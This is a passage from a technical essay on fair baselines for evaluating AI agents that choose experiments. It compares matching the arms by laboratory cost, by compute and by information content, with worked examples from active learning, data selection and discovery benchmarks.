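| Method | Labels bought | Spent at sellers' asking prices | Spent when price depends on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest variance | 11 | £4.56 | £10.56 |
| Committee | 10 | £3.89 | £10.08 |
| Corrected random | 20 | £10.08 | £9.98 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | £7.96 | £10.31 |

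When budgets are matched by number of experiments, buying the cheapest first looks like the worst method. At the asking prices, however, it costs 21 percent less than random selection. The greatest-variance method costs 55 percent less than random selection, but only 43 percent less than buying the cheapest first.

The last column is nearly constant because the buyer pays about £0.50 for each percentage point of improvement, so every method that reaches the target costs about £10. A price tied to the improvement can't show which method is more efficient.

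The asking prices also account for part of the saving. Huang and Pinson invented them from each house's distance to a metro station, ranging from £0.60 for the nearest house to £0.10 for the farthest. Labels cost £0.41 on average with the greatest-variance method and £0.50 with random selection, so the informative examples were cheaper. Remote houses are probably unusual in these data, which would make them both informative and cheap. If the price scale had been reversed, making the nearest houses the cheapest, the same purchases would have cost £3.14 with the greatest-variance method and £3.92 with random selection, and the saving would have fallen from 55 to 20 percent.

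In the paper's second test, on forecasting a building's energy use, every label cost £30 and each method could buy 40, so matching by cost was the same as matching by number of labels. Random selection reduced the error by 12.7 percent, compared with 11.1 and 11.4 percent for the active methods.

The corrected random baseline isn't fully passive, because it uses each result to decide whether to keep the data. A cleaner cost-aware baseline would use only the price list and follow a rule fixed before the first experiment. One such rule is to choose each kind of experiment with a probability inversely proportional to its price, so that on average the arm spends the same amount on each kind. With the two prices in *DrugTargetWorld*, $2 million would buy about nine experiments under this rule, including two or three knockdowns. An arm that bought the cheapest experiments first would never run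 a knockdown, so it could never detect a delayed effect.

A strict limit on annotation time per example has a similar weakness. *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2010) tested three ways to make active selection account for annotation time. A limit of 7.5 seconds per sentence helped at first, but the supply of useful sentences that could be annotated that quickly ran out. The program's score then peaked at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 under a limit of 15 seconds.

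The other two methods weigh a sentence's usefulness against the time it takes to annotate. One ranks sentences by usefulness and by how quickly they can be annotated, then combines the ranks. It did no better than random selection when both ranks had equal weight. The other divides usefulness by annotation time. It did worse than random selection when Tomanek and Hahn used the program's raw uncertainty to measure usefulness, because twice the uncertainty doesn't mean twice the benefit. After they rescaled the uncertainty, this method beat ordinary active selection in the early rounds. Their best result saved up to 54 percent of annotation time compared with random selection, but it also relied on people labeling only the uncertain words in each chosen sentence.

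Automated laboratories can also save money by using a cheap measurement to decide whether an expensive one is worthwhile. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes an agent-run laboratory that does this. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) simulates experiments with two stages, where the second can cost ten times as much as the first. At that ratio, stopping after the first stage costs one eleventh as much as running both. The paper's method can pause an experiment after the first stage and resume it later. It came closest to the best possible result for a given cost, and it used data more efficiently when the second stage was expensive than when both stages cost the same. If the agent can stop an experiment early, an expert design used as the passive arm should also be allowed a cheap screening stage.

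For a laboratory that wants to know whether an agent saves money, the cost-aware passive arm is the relevant comparison, because staff can read a price list without an agent. Adding a random arm that ignores prices shows how much of the agent's lead comes from avoiding expensive experiments. All arms also need the same rule for when the budget runs out. In Huang and Pinson's energy test, where the methods checked the budget only before each purchase, one method spent £1,242.77 on a £1,200 budget.

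## Matching by compute

Matching by compute counts the computation that the agent itself uses, which laboratory costs leave out. Including it can reverse a result. In the threshold search, random data performed as well as experiments chosen by the agent once each decision took as much computation as about 35 experiments.

### Where an agent's compute goes

An agent uses compute to run experiments, to decide on the next one, to fit models to the results so far, and to draw its final conclusion:

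compute = n·(r + d + f) + q

Here n is the number of experiments, r is the compute for running one, d is the compute for deliberating over it, f is the compute for fitting models after it, and q is the compute for the final conclusion. A passive arm with data fixed in advance needs only n·r + q.

The split between time spent on numerical fitting and time spent on language model calls varies widely between systems. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent spends most of its time on fitting and only a small fraction on calls. Murphy compared it with a method that spends all its time on the language model, because it puts all the data into the prompt and asks directly for a prediction.

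Deliberation also takes more compute as a run goes on, because an agent usually rereads its record before each choice. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each experiment adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning and results. The model then reads 290,000 tokens over 20 experiments and about 2.1 million over 60, which is about seven times as many tokens for three times as many experiments.

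### Three ways to give the passive arm the same compute

Suppose an agent runs 20 experiments. It uses 15,000 tokens to choose each one and 30,000 to reach its conclusion, for a total of 330,000. A learner that receives 20 random experiments needs only the 30,000 for the conclusion. To match the budgets, the evaluator can give the learner the other 300,000 tokens for more experiments, more inference from the same data, or more attempts.

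One way to match compute is to give the random baseline extra experiments that use as much compute as the AI spends on deliberation. This tests whether deliberation finds better data than the same compute spent on random experiments. The comparison makes sense when an experiment is itself a large computation, such as a training run, but not in a simulated enzyme world. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the simulator can calculate a reaction rate in perhaps a thousand, so the compute for one token could run 200 million experiments. An evaluator who wants this comparison in a simulated world has to assign each experiment the price of a real one.

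If the learner gets more inference, it keeps its 20 random experiments but may use all 330,000 tokens to reason about them. This tests whether the agent's lead comes from its choices or from thinking longer, since an agent that revises its hypotheses before every experiment is also working on its final answer. Some learners will stop well before the limit, so the evaluator should compare the number of tokens each arm actually used.

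The 330,000 tokens are also enough for the passive arm to draw eleven separate conclusions and keep the best one. This tests whether a connected series of decisions does better than repeated independent attempts. If one attempt finds the right law 20 percent of the time, at least one of eleven independent attempts finds it 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^11). But the passive arm scores 91 percent only if a selector always picks the right law when it is among the eleven. Checking them against the hidden truth would give this arm information that the agent never had. A fair selector uses only data, such as a few experiments held back from the fitting, and will sometimes pick the wrong law. Attempts by one model on one dataset also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure will be lower still.

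### When to leave compute out

Compute doesn't matter when an experiment costs far more than the deliberation behind it. Let c be the price of an experiment, d the price of the deliberation and fitting that go with it, and S the speed-up factor. The active arm saves money if S·(c + d) < c, which means

d/c < 1/S − 1.

An agent that needs a quarter as many experiments as random choice (S = 0.25) can, for each experiment it runs, use up to three times that experiment's compute on deliberation. At S = 0.5 the limit equals the experiment's compute, and at S = 0.9 it is only 11 percent of it.

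If deliberation costs 1 percent as much as the experiment, counting it changes which method wins only when S is between 0.99 and 1, and few benchmarks could detect a difference that small. In *DrugTargetWorld*, where a cell test costs $150,000, a model would have to spend $1,500 on each decision to reach 1 percent. Murphy gives the same reason for counting only experiments, using laboratory assays and clinical trials as examples.

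### Random search with a doubled budget

The case S = 0.5 has come up before in machine learning. Before training a model, developers have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust. Random search tries settings at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting.

In *Hyperband*, Jamieson compared random search with two Bayesian methods, SMAC and TPE, on 117 datasets. The Bayesian methods ranked higher on average, but rankings don't show the size of a lead. On twelve datasets picked at random, no method had a clear lead in test error after an hour. Random search run for twice as long beat both Bayesian methods. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a text on optimisation, recommends random search with double the number of queries as a "simple but hard-to-beat benchmark". Jamieson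 and Talwalkar stand by the finding in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026), a talk given ten years after their original paper.

A method that loses to doubled random search has an S above 0.5. By the formula above, its decisions would use more compute than they saved if each one took as much compute as a training run. Bayesian methods usually decide much faster than that, so doubling gives random search more compute than they used. Losing to doubled random search therefore shows that their advantage was small, but it doesn't show that they wasted compute.

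Doubling the number of random experiments helps most where many settings are nearly as good as the best. With 200 random settings, the chance that at least one is in the top 1 percent is 87 percent, and with 400 it is 98 percent, so a clever method has little left to gain. In the threshold search, however, going from 7 random experiments to 14 narrows the interval only from 0.22 to 0.125, still much wider than the agent's 0.0078.

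Jamieson argues that the Bayesian methods had enough training runs to learn from, because random search completed at least 200 runs on more than half of the datasets, in a space with about 15 effective dimensions. Later evidence is more favourable to informed choice. Bayesian methods clearly beat random search in a 2020 competition that scored tuning methods on hidden problems.

More random search can make the result worse. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), which tunes models for tabular data, found that the average score of random search peaked at 500 to 750 settings and was lower at 4,000, because a larger search is more likely to pick settings that fit the validation data by luck. A list of 200 settings chosen in advance scored higher than the 4,000 random ones. This list isn't adaptive, so it resembles an expert design, but the count of 200 leaves out the compute used to choose it. The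 paper used 2,000 settings and 2,000 datasets to compare sources of synthetic data for choosing such lists. That could mean four million fits for each type of model, which is worthwhile only if many people use the list.

Random search can also use its compute better by stopping weak training runs early, so a random arm that has to finish every run is weaker than it needs to be when compute is the budget. Jamieson's method, Hyperband, can start with 81 random settings and train each for one unit of time. It keeps the best third, trains those for three units, and continues in this way until one setting has trained for 81. Each of the five rounds takes 81 units, so the whole procedure tries 81 settings with the compute of five complete runs.

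### Choosing training data on a compute budget

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put the cost of choosing and the cost of learning into one budget. The task is to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train it further for a particular purpose, on examples from a pool of nearly 100 million tokens. The constraint is

cost of training on the chosen examples + cost of scoring every example in the pool ≤ K.

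The second term covers the whole pool, so it is the same whether the method then keeps 2.5 percent of the examples or half of them. Yin and Rush compared random choice with four scoring methods:

- BM25 measures how many words an example shares with sample questions from the target task.
- Embed makes a similar comparison with a small neural network.
- PPL measures how well a language model with 7 billion parameters predicts each example.
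- LESS, one of the baselines in Kang and colleagues' study, here uses a model of the same size to estimate each example's benefit.

The operation counts in the paper imply the following selection costs, as a percentage of the cost of training once on the whole pool.

| Method | Training a 7-billion model | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
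| PPL | 34 | 18 | 3 |
| LESS | 184 | 98 | 17 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS takes more compute than training on the whole pool. Results from more than 600 trained models match the table. BM25 and Embed were best for the 7-billion model. They were still preferable at 13 billion, although PPL came close when it kept more of the data. PPL and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion, once the budget allowed training on more than about 5 percent of the pool.

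If we count only training compute, LESS consistently performs best, with PPL the closest competitor. An evaluator who matched the arms by number of training tokens would therefore recommend LESS, even though it performs worst for a small model when total compute is counted.

Yin and Rush estimate from their results at 7 and 13 billion parameters that PPL is worth the compute it uses when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and LESS when it is about 10 times as large. The 70-billion runs support the estimate for LESS. No run tested the estimate for PPL directly, because the paper has no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

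A fixed amount of selection compute is easier to justify when several models share it. LESS can reuse most of its calculations for new target tasks, so with m tasks, each model's share is 1/m. On a test of general knowledge, LESS matched the best low-compute methods at 10 tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model and at 5 tasks for the 13-billion-parameter model. In both cases, its selection compute per task had fallen to about a fifth of a full training pass, close to the 17 percent at which it was already worthwhile for a single 70-billion-parameter model.

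The compute an agent spends on deliberation is harder to spread across uses than the compute a selection method spends on scoring. Many learners can use the data that an agent gathers in one hidden world, but those data contain no information about the next world. The agent also uses more compute with every experiment, whereas a selection method scores its pool once.

Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, add that the best data depend on how much training will follow. In one test they trained GPT-2, a small language model, either on 1,000 high-quality examples or on those plus 9,000 ordinary ones. The budget is the number of examples the model processes, including repeats. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

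| Examples processed | 1,000 high-quality examples | All 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.01 | 8.26 |
| 20,000 | 8.02 | 8.01 |
| 30,000 | 8.21 | 7.90 |
| 50,000 | 8.87 | 7.77 |

At the largest budget, the model had seen each high-quality example 50 times and was getting worse. The two columns have equal compute in every row, but which one performs better changes from row to row.

That budget leaves out the compute used for selection. Wan and colleagues list it separately, in multiples of one full training run. Random choice followed by training takes 1, simple scoring methods take 1.2, and Data Shapley, which estimates each example's contribution, takes 11 to 101. They argue that selection compute is secondary because people can reuse a good subset many times. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, say that compute-heavy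 selection is justified only if its compute is spread over enough later training. Otherwise, simple rules or random choice use compute better.

The more recent *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the compute used for selection as well as training. In it, a small model trained on 1 billion selected tokens beat one trained on 10 billion tokens without selection. The paper notes that this tenfold reduction applies only to training data. With selection included, the smaller run took 69.3 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models). If training operations and GPU hours grow in proportion to the number of tokens, the reduction is about sixfold in arithmetic operations but about fourfold in GPU hours, because the selection steps use the hardware less efficiently. On the same assumption, selection takes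 about 60 percent of the GPU hours at 1 billion tokens. At 4 billion tokens, its share is 42 percent.

### A research loop against independent draws

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether a long series of connected steps beats repeated attempts by the same model. The model, GLM-4.7, had to write a program that finds motifs, short DNA patterns that a protein binds to. In the full design, the model wrote a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each program, then explained any difference between the prediction and the result. Nine other designs removed or changed parts of this procedure. Smith ran each design ten times and compared the runs after 15 scored programs.

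In an independent draw, the model writes one program and never sees a score. Smith collected 114 draws with the full design's prompt and 88 with a prompt that left out the scientific method, then calculated the average best score among 15 draws. Both arms therefore use 15 evaluations.

| Design | Score | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and the last attempt | 0.890 | 6.9 million |
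| Full design without explaining failed predictions | 0.854 | 49.8 million |
| No scientific method, but with record files | 0.850 | 37.5 million |
| Best of 15 independent draws | 0.846 | about 15 million |
| No scientific method | 0.846 | – |
| Full design | 0.794 | 111.4 million |

Seven of the ten designs failed to beat the set of 88 draws, and only one, the minimal prompt, clearly beat the set of 114. The full design scored below both sets and, by Smith's count, used 7 to 8 times as many tokens as 15 draws. That ratio may be too high because some runs continued past the fifteenth program. The paper's figures for tokens per point gained imply that the first 15 programs used about 65 million tokens, a little over 4 times as many as the 15 draws.

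Smith registered the main score and the planned comparisons before the first run and dated twelve later amendments. Smith also registered the expectation that no reduced design would beat the full one. At least one did, so Smith reports that result as exploratory. Smith added four designs later, including the minimal prompt.

Only two designs can be compared with draws from their own prompt. The full design did worse than its draws, and the design without the scientific method tied with its draws. The minimal prompt has no such draws, so some of its lead may come from a better prompt rather than from the loop.

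Matching by tokens would change the comparison again. The minimal prompt used less than half as many tokens as 15 draws, so it wins under either rule. The two designs just above the draws in the table used as many tokens per run as about 50 and 38 draws. The best of all 88 draws scored 0.854, so probably neither design would keep a clear lead at equal compute.

The minimal prompt's advantage also disappeared on 53 real datasets not used in the search. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best program from any loop scored 0.877, the best independent draw 0.876 and the best from the minimal prompt 0.874. Smith found these programs by scoring hundreds on the real data, which a normal search couldn't do. The best independent draw had scored an unremarkable 0.802 during the search, so picking the program with the highest search score would have missed it.

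Optimising the search score for too long made programs worse on the real data. In one run, a program's score on the real data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while its search score kept rising. In the set of 114, choosing the top scorer from more independent draws also produced worse programs on the real data. An evaluator who lets the passive arm keep its best attempt therefore needs separate data for choosing that attempt and for scoring it.

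Smith's agents were searching for a good algorithm rather than a hidden law, so the study is weak evidence about whether adapting helps an agent discover a law. Each program is both an experiment and a possible final answer, so an attempt that ignores all earlier results can still win. In a hidden world, an experiment only provides evidence. For example, bisection finds a threshold because each test depends on the previous answers, and 15 guesses made without any data would not replace it.

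The control applies to hidden worlds better than the result does. The best score among independent attempts rises as the number of attempts grows, so a rising score during a run doesn't by itself show learning. To rule out this explanation in a hidden world, an evaluator can compare the agent with repeated attempts by the same model on random data, and report the comparison at equal tokens as well as at equal numbers of experiments.

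### Tokens, processor time or money

Token counts are hard to compare across models because larger models use more compute per token. By Yin and Rush's figures, training on a token takes about 11 times as many operations with a 70-billion-parameter model as with a 7-billion one. The count also depends on how it treats text the model rereads. In Smith's full design, the counted total was 111 million tokens, but the model also reread about 2.5 times that many from storage. Including those in full would raise the total to about 390 million. Text the model wrote accounted for only about 4 percent of the spending.

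A token count also leaves out numerical fitting. Murphy's agent does its fitting on ordinary processors, while language models run on specialised ones. Murphy therefore considers the agent's compute hard to match with that of the prompt-only method, and compares the two methods by number of experiments. Processor time would cover both kinds of work, but an hour on a laptop is not equivalent to an hour on a GPU.

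Computing and experiments can be measured in one unit by pricing both in money. *Feature Alignment* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2024) does this to compare ways of choosing images for people to label. Standard active learning retrains a large network before each round of choices. A cheaper version runs the network once and then retrains only a small classifier. They priced the computing at Amazon's cloud rates and the labels at the rates of its crowd-work service, with three people checking each image. The cheaper version greatly reduced the computing bill, but it chose less useful images and needed more labels to reach the same accuracy. Those extra labels can cost more than the computing saved, and a comparison by compute alone would leave them out.

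A total in money is valid only while the prices used to calculate it hold. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates how to divide a fixed budget between training data and compute. When data become 1,000 times as expensive relative to compute, the best share to spend on data rises from 12 to 86 percent. The model then trains on about a hundredth as much data and makes about 1,250 passes through them instead of 3.

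Falling compute prices can reverse the result of an earlier comparison between an agent and random choice. Suppose an agent needs 0.8 times as many experiments as random choice (S = 0.8), and each experiment costs $5 plus $3 for the agent's deliberation. For every $5 that random choice spends, the agent spends 0.8 × $8 = $6.40, so it is more expensive. If the price of running the model falls to a tenth, the agent spends 0.8 × $5.30 = $4.24 on the same experiments and becomes the cheaper option.

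Some conclusions are less sensitive to price changes. If the experiments are themselves training runs, their price may fall along with the price of deliberation, leaving the comparison almost unchanged. The ratio of tokens between Smith's loops and draws is also the same at any price, because both use the same model. Readers can't tell which conclusions depend on prices if a report gives only dollars, so it should also give the tokens, the processor hours and the date of the prices so that they can redo the calculation later.

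## Matching by information content

Matching by information content compares datasets by how much information they provide about the hidden truth, rather than by the number of experiments, their cost or the compute behind them. To use this rule, an evaluator needs a measure of information and has to decide whose knowledge that measure describes.

### Expected information gain

Suppose an agent has to determine whether an inhibition is competitive or non-competitive and considers both equally likely. It has a crude test that reports a reaction as "fast" or "slow". At the settings the agent picks, the test reports "fast" 90 percent of the time if the inhibition is competitive and 20 percent of the time if it is non-competitive.

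Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 0 when one possibility is certain. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each law after each result.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of competitive inhibition afterwards | Bits of uncertainty left | Bits gained |
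|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Slow | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Expected information gain is the average of the last column, weighted by the chance of each result. Here it is 0.40 bits. Lindley (1956) introduced this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

The same quantity is the mutual information between the hidden truth and the result, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain. We can therefore also calculate it as the uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty about the result that would remain if we knew the law:

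H(0.55) − (H(0.9) + H(0.2))/2 = 0.40 bits.

This version is often easier to use in a simulated world, because the program specifies how likely each result is under each law.

An exact measurement of the rate can be far more or far less informative than the crude test. With the constants and 5 percent noise used earlier for these two laws, one measurement gives almost 1 bit at S = 50 but only 0.007 bits at S = 0.1. Even about a hundred repeats at S = 0.1, enough to separate the laws by two standard errors, give only about half a bit in total.

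An evaluator can add the bits from successive experiments only if they update the probabilities after each result. The first run of the crude test yields 0.40 bits on average, and the second adds only 0.21. An evaluator who multiplied 0.40 by three to score three runs would credit the agent with 1.2 bits, more than the 1 bit needed to answer the question.

The number of bits also depends on the question. An experiment may provide a lot of information about the constants in a rate law but little about which law is correct. Murphy points out that if two laws make the same predictions under every condition of interest, an agent that only has to predict never needs to tell them apart. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, says there isn't even general agreement on what counts as a valid measure of an experiment's information. A report that matches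 by information therefore has to state which measure it uses and which unknown quantity the information is about.

### Information gained on a single run

The information gained on one run can differ greatly from the expected gain and can even be negative. Suppose the agent starts out 90 percent sure that the inhibition is competitive, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The crude test now has an expected gain of 0.16 bits. But if the result is "slow", the probability of competitive inhibition falls to 53 percent and the uncertainty rises to almost 1 bit, so the gain is −0.53 bits.

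Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, explains why this is consistent with an expected gain that is never negative. The expected gain weights each result by the probability the agent assigns it, and the agent considers results that would increase its uncertainty unlikely. If its starting beliefs are wrong, though, such results can occur often enough to make the average gain over real runs negative too.

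In a simulated world, the evaluator knows the truth and can use a better measure for a single run:

information gained = log2(probability of the truth after / probability of the truth before).

| True law | Probability before | Probability after "slow" | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.90 | 0.53 | −0.77 |
| Non-competitive | 0.10 | 0.47 | +2.23 |

If the inhibition is non-competitive, the result that made the agent less certain also moved it much closer to the right answer. Enßlin (2025), in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, derives a general version of this measure. Enßlin illustrates the need for it with a person who becomes firmly convinced that a coin shows tails when it shows heads. The person's uncertainty has fallen by a full bit, even though they know less than before.

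The evaluator should match budgets on expected information gain or on the average gain over many runs. Matching run by run would give the passive arm more data when the agent got a lucky result and less when it got an unlucky one.

### Whose uncertainty counts

The uncertainty can belong to an ideal reasoner, to the agent that chooses the experiments, or to the learner that draws the conclusion. An ideal reasoner starts with the correct probability of each hypothesis, knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis, and applies Bayes' rule without error. Nobody knows these probabilities in a real laboratory, but they can be part of the program in a simulated world, so the evaluator can compute what an ideal reasoner would believe after any series of experiments.

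Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, do this in ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory in which a language model has to identify a protein. Each world has eight invented classes of protein and six kinds of measurement. Filbry and colleagues track three sets of beliefs:

- the language model's own beliefs after the experiments it chose
- an ideal reasoner's beliefs after the same experiments
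- an ideal reasoner's beliefs after experiments it chose itself

Suppose all eight classes start out equally likely, and these three end up assigning probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 to the true class. Their gains are 1, 2 and 2.85 bits, so the model lost 0.85 bits through its choice of experiments and 1 bit through its reasoning. Enßlin calls the ratio of achieved to ideal gain "cognitive fidelity", which is 1/2 here for the data the model had. Single runs are noisy, so an evaluator should average the gains over many runs before taking the ratio.

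Without written reasoning, every model that Filbry and colleagues tested ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 points below the ideal experimenter's. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal experimenter in the simpler worlds. In harder worlds, where the probabilities have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal experimenter when it could run Python code but did much worse when it couldn't.

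This suggests that much of the shortfall came from inference. It doesn't prove that the models choose experiments well, because the choice may not matter much with only six kinds of measurement available. The ideal experimenter isn't a strict upper limit either, because it always picks the most informative next experiment, and Rainforth and colleagues note that this can be worse than planning several steps ahead.

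The agent's own uncertainty is harder to measure, because the evaluator has to ask for it and the answers may be inconsistent. When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, most sets of answers broke basic rules of probability. Within a single conversation, Gemini's answers did so in only 10 percent of cases. Evaluators who use an agent's stated beliefs should therefore collect them in one conversation.

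Data that are informative for one learner may be less useful to another. The experiments that Murphy's system chose helped its own learner, but a language model that predicted directly from the data in its prompt did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself. Even if two datasets contain the same number of bits for an ideal reasoner, one may be much easier for a particular learner to use.

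Even in a simulated world, calculating the ideal reasoner's beliefs exactly can take too much computation. In the test with 20 candidate reaction mechanisms, Kuroki and colleagues approximated expected information gain by fitting each mechanism's constants to the data and then treating those constants as known. Experiments chosen this way led to the right mechanism more often than those chosen by any language model. However, the experiments chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, left less uncertainty about the mechanism than those chosen by either automatic baseline.

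An agent's explanation of why an experiment is informative can't replace such a calculation. Kuroki and colleagues also told nine models to reason in four steps, which included predicting how the mechanisms' results would differ. All nine then received higher scores for their written predictions, but their accuracy changed by −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

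### How BoxingGym scores experiments

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, score each chosen experiment by its expected information gain. Their ten environments include locating hidden signal sources, tracking the spread of a disease and predicting how people trade off immediate against delayed rewards. Each environment is a program that draws hidden parameters at random and then simulates results, so the evaluator can estimate the gain by simulation:

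1. Draw a set of hidden parameters and simulate the result of the experiment.
2. Calculate how likely that result is under those parameters.
3. Calculate how likely it is on average under many other random draws of the parameters.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods, and average it over many simulated results.

An informative experiment gives a high ratio, because its result fits the parameters that produced it much better than it fits others. The method needs a lot of computation. With 1,000 simulated results and 1,000 comparison draws for each, evaluating one experiment takes about a million likelihood calculations.

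Faster approximations can be good enough for choosing experiments but misleading for measuring how much information they provide. Murphy gives one such formula, which is half the logarithm of 1 plus the ratio of the variance between the laws' predictions to the noise variance. For the two inhibition laws at S = 50, it gives about 2.6 bits, although the question contains only 1 bit. Murphy describes the formula as an upper bound, so an evaluator who used it to match datasets could credit the agent with more information than exists.

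Gandhi and colleagues turn the estimate into a score called regret:

regret = highest expected gain among 100 random experiments − expected gain of the agent's experiment.

Lower regret is better, but the best of 100 random experiments is a demanding standard. If the gains of random experiments were spread evenly between 0 and 1 bit, the best of 100 would gain about 0.99 bits and the average one 0.5. An agent whose experiments each gained 0.8 bits would have a regret of 0.19, even though they beat four out of five random experiments. Since a random passive arm consists of ordinary random experiments, the evaluator should also report the average of the 100, which requires no further computation.

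GPT-4o had the lowest regret of six models and also predicted well in several environments. Qwen-32B had higher regret but predicted well in some. In the environment about delayed rewards, GPT-4o's prediction error rose as it ran more experiments. An ideal reasoner expects to know more after each informative experiment, so the rise probably reflects poor inference rather than poor experiments. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to a few observations.

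Regret measures information per experiment, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not account for resource constraints. An experiment that uses twice the resources of another scores better even if it yields only slightly more information.

### Why equal information can't test the choice of experiments

Choosing experiments well means getting more information from the same resources. If an evaluator adds random data until the passive arm has as much information as the agent, the extra data cancel the advantage the comparison was meant to measure. An ideal learner would then do about equally well in both arms, as in the threshold search. With a real learner, any remaining gap shows how well it handles the two kinds of data.

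Because of this objection, matching by information can't directly test selection skill, but the calculation still has two uses. One is to test inference separately from selection. For the two inhibition laws, about 400 measurements at S = 0.1 together give 0.9 bits, nearly as much as one measurement at S = 50. A learner that picks the right law from the one measurement but not from the 400 has trouble combining weak evidence. For the strictest test of inference, the evaluator gives both arms identical data.

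The other use is to turn the question round and ask how many random experiments carry as much information as the agent's:

equivalent number = smallest n for which n random experiments have at least the agent's expected information gain.

In the threshold search, the agent's 7 experiments gave as much information as about 194 random ones. This number measures selection skill, and it doesn't depend on any particular learner if the evaluator uses the ideal reasoner's uncertainty. It can also be used to compare costs. If the agent's experiments cost $100 each and random ones cost $5 each, the agent spent $700 on information that would have cost about $970 to get at random.

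Sometimes no number of random experiments is enough, for example when their range leaves out the settings that matter. The evaluator should then report that the random arm can't reach the agent's level, instead of quoting a very large multiple.

### Power and effective sample size as substitutes

Expected information gain requires a probability for every possible truth, which an evaluator may not have. Statistical power requires much less. It is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To compare the average outcomes of two equal groups, the standard approximation for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level is

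n = 16·σ²/δ² rows per group,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 1 and δ is 0.5, each group needs 64 rows, for a total of 128.

Now suppose that only one row in ten of the passive data received the treatment. Matching by power would then give the passive arm about 356 rows against the agent's 128, because the small treated group limits the precision of the comparison.

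Information content can also be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of rows from a reference design that would give an equally precise estimate. The 356 unbalanced rows, for example, have an effective sample size of 128 balanced rows. The earlier correction for several readings from one experiment also gives an effective sample size.

The choice of settings matters in the same way. Suppose the agent wants to estimate the slope of a straight line and takes half its measurements at each end of the allowed range. The precision depends on the squared distances of the settings from their average, and these are on average a third as large for settings drawn uniformly at random. Ten measurements at the ends therefore give about the same precision as 30 random ones. But if the relationship is curved, measurements at the two ends can't reveal the curve, while 30 random ones probably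 can. Power and effective sample size are each defined for a single question, so a dataset that scores high on either measure for one question may be useless for another.

Repeated rows can make a dataset look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues found that an early version of Causal Discovery Bench could return the same simulated individual more than once, which shrank the calculated standard errors without adding information. For example, drawing 500 times with replacement from a population of 500 yields only about 316 different individuals. When they reran 480 matched pairs of runs with the fault corrected, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

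### Causal Discovery Bench sets budgets by power

Causal Discovery Bench shows how much datasets of the same size can differ in information. An agent looks for the direct causes of an outcome and can buy observations, which record the variables as they are, or more expensive interventions, which set chosen variables to one value in half of the rows and a different value in the rest. The price of an intervention depends only on the number of rows, so the agent can hold all the other variables fixed at no extra cost.

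Holding other variables fixed matters because a variable can affect the outcome through another one. Suppose that raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, and that each unit of Z raises the outcome by 3. An uncontrolled experiment on X shows an effect of 6, although X has no direct effect. If the agent holds Z fixed, the effect disappears. More rows from the uncontrolled experiment would make the estimate of 6 more precise but no closer to the direct effect of 0.

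#### Equal volume with different information

Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ready-made data. It succeeded in 14 of 15 worlds with data from controlled experiments and in 9 with data from uncontrolled ones. The two datasets had the same volume and controlled rows cost no more, so the datasets would have counted as equal if matched by number of experiments, rows or cost.

A difference in information may not explain the whole gap. The uncontrolled data also record the other variables, so a careful analyst could have adjusted for some of the indirect effects. The model could also obtain more data in both conditions. The evidence is limited because there were only 15 worlds. Even if every world where the results differed favored the same condition, a gap of five worlds would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

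#### The price of an adequately powered set of tests

Liu and colleagues calculate a reference price for each world:

B_test = 10·(p + 1)·c_o + min(2k, p)·(16σ²/δ²)·c_e

Here p is the number of candidate variables, k is the number of true direct causes, c_o is the price of an observed row, and c_e is the price of an intervention row. The noise variance is σ², and δ is the smallest direct effect possible in the world. The first term covers a screening round, with ten observed rows for each candidate and ten for the outcome. The second covers a controlled test of each candidate that passes the screening. The formula allows for 2k candidates to pass, since screening lets some false ones through.

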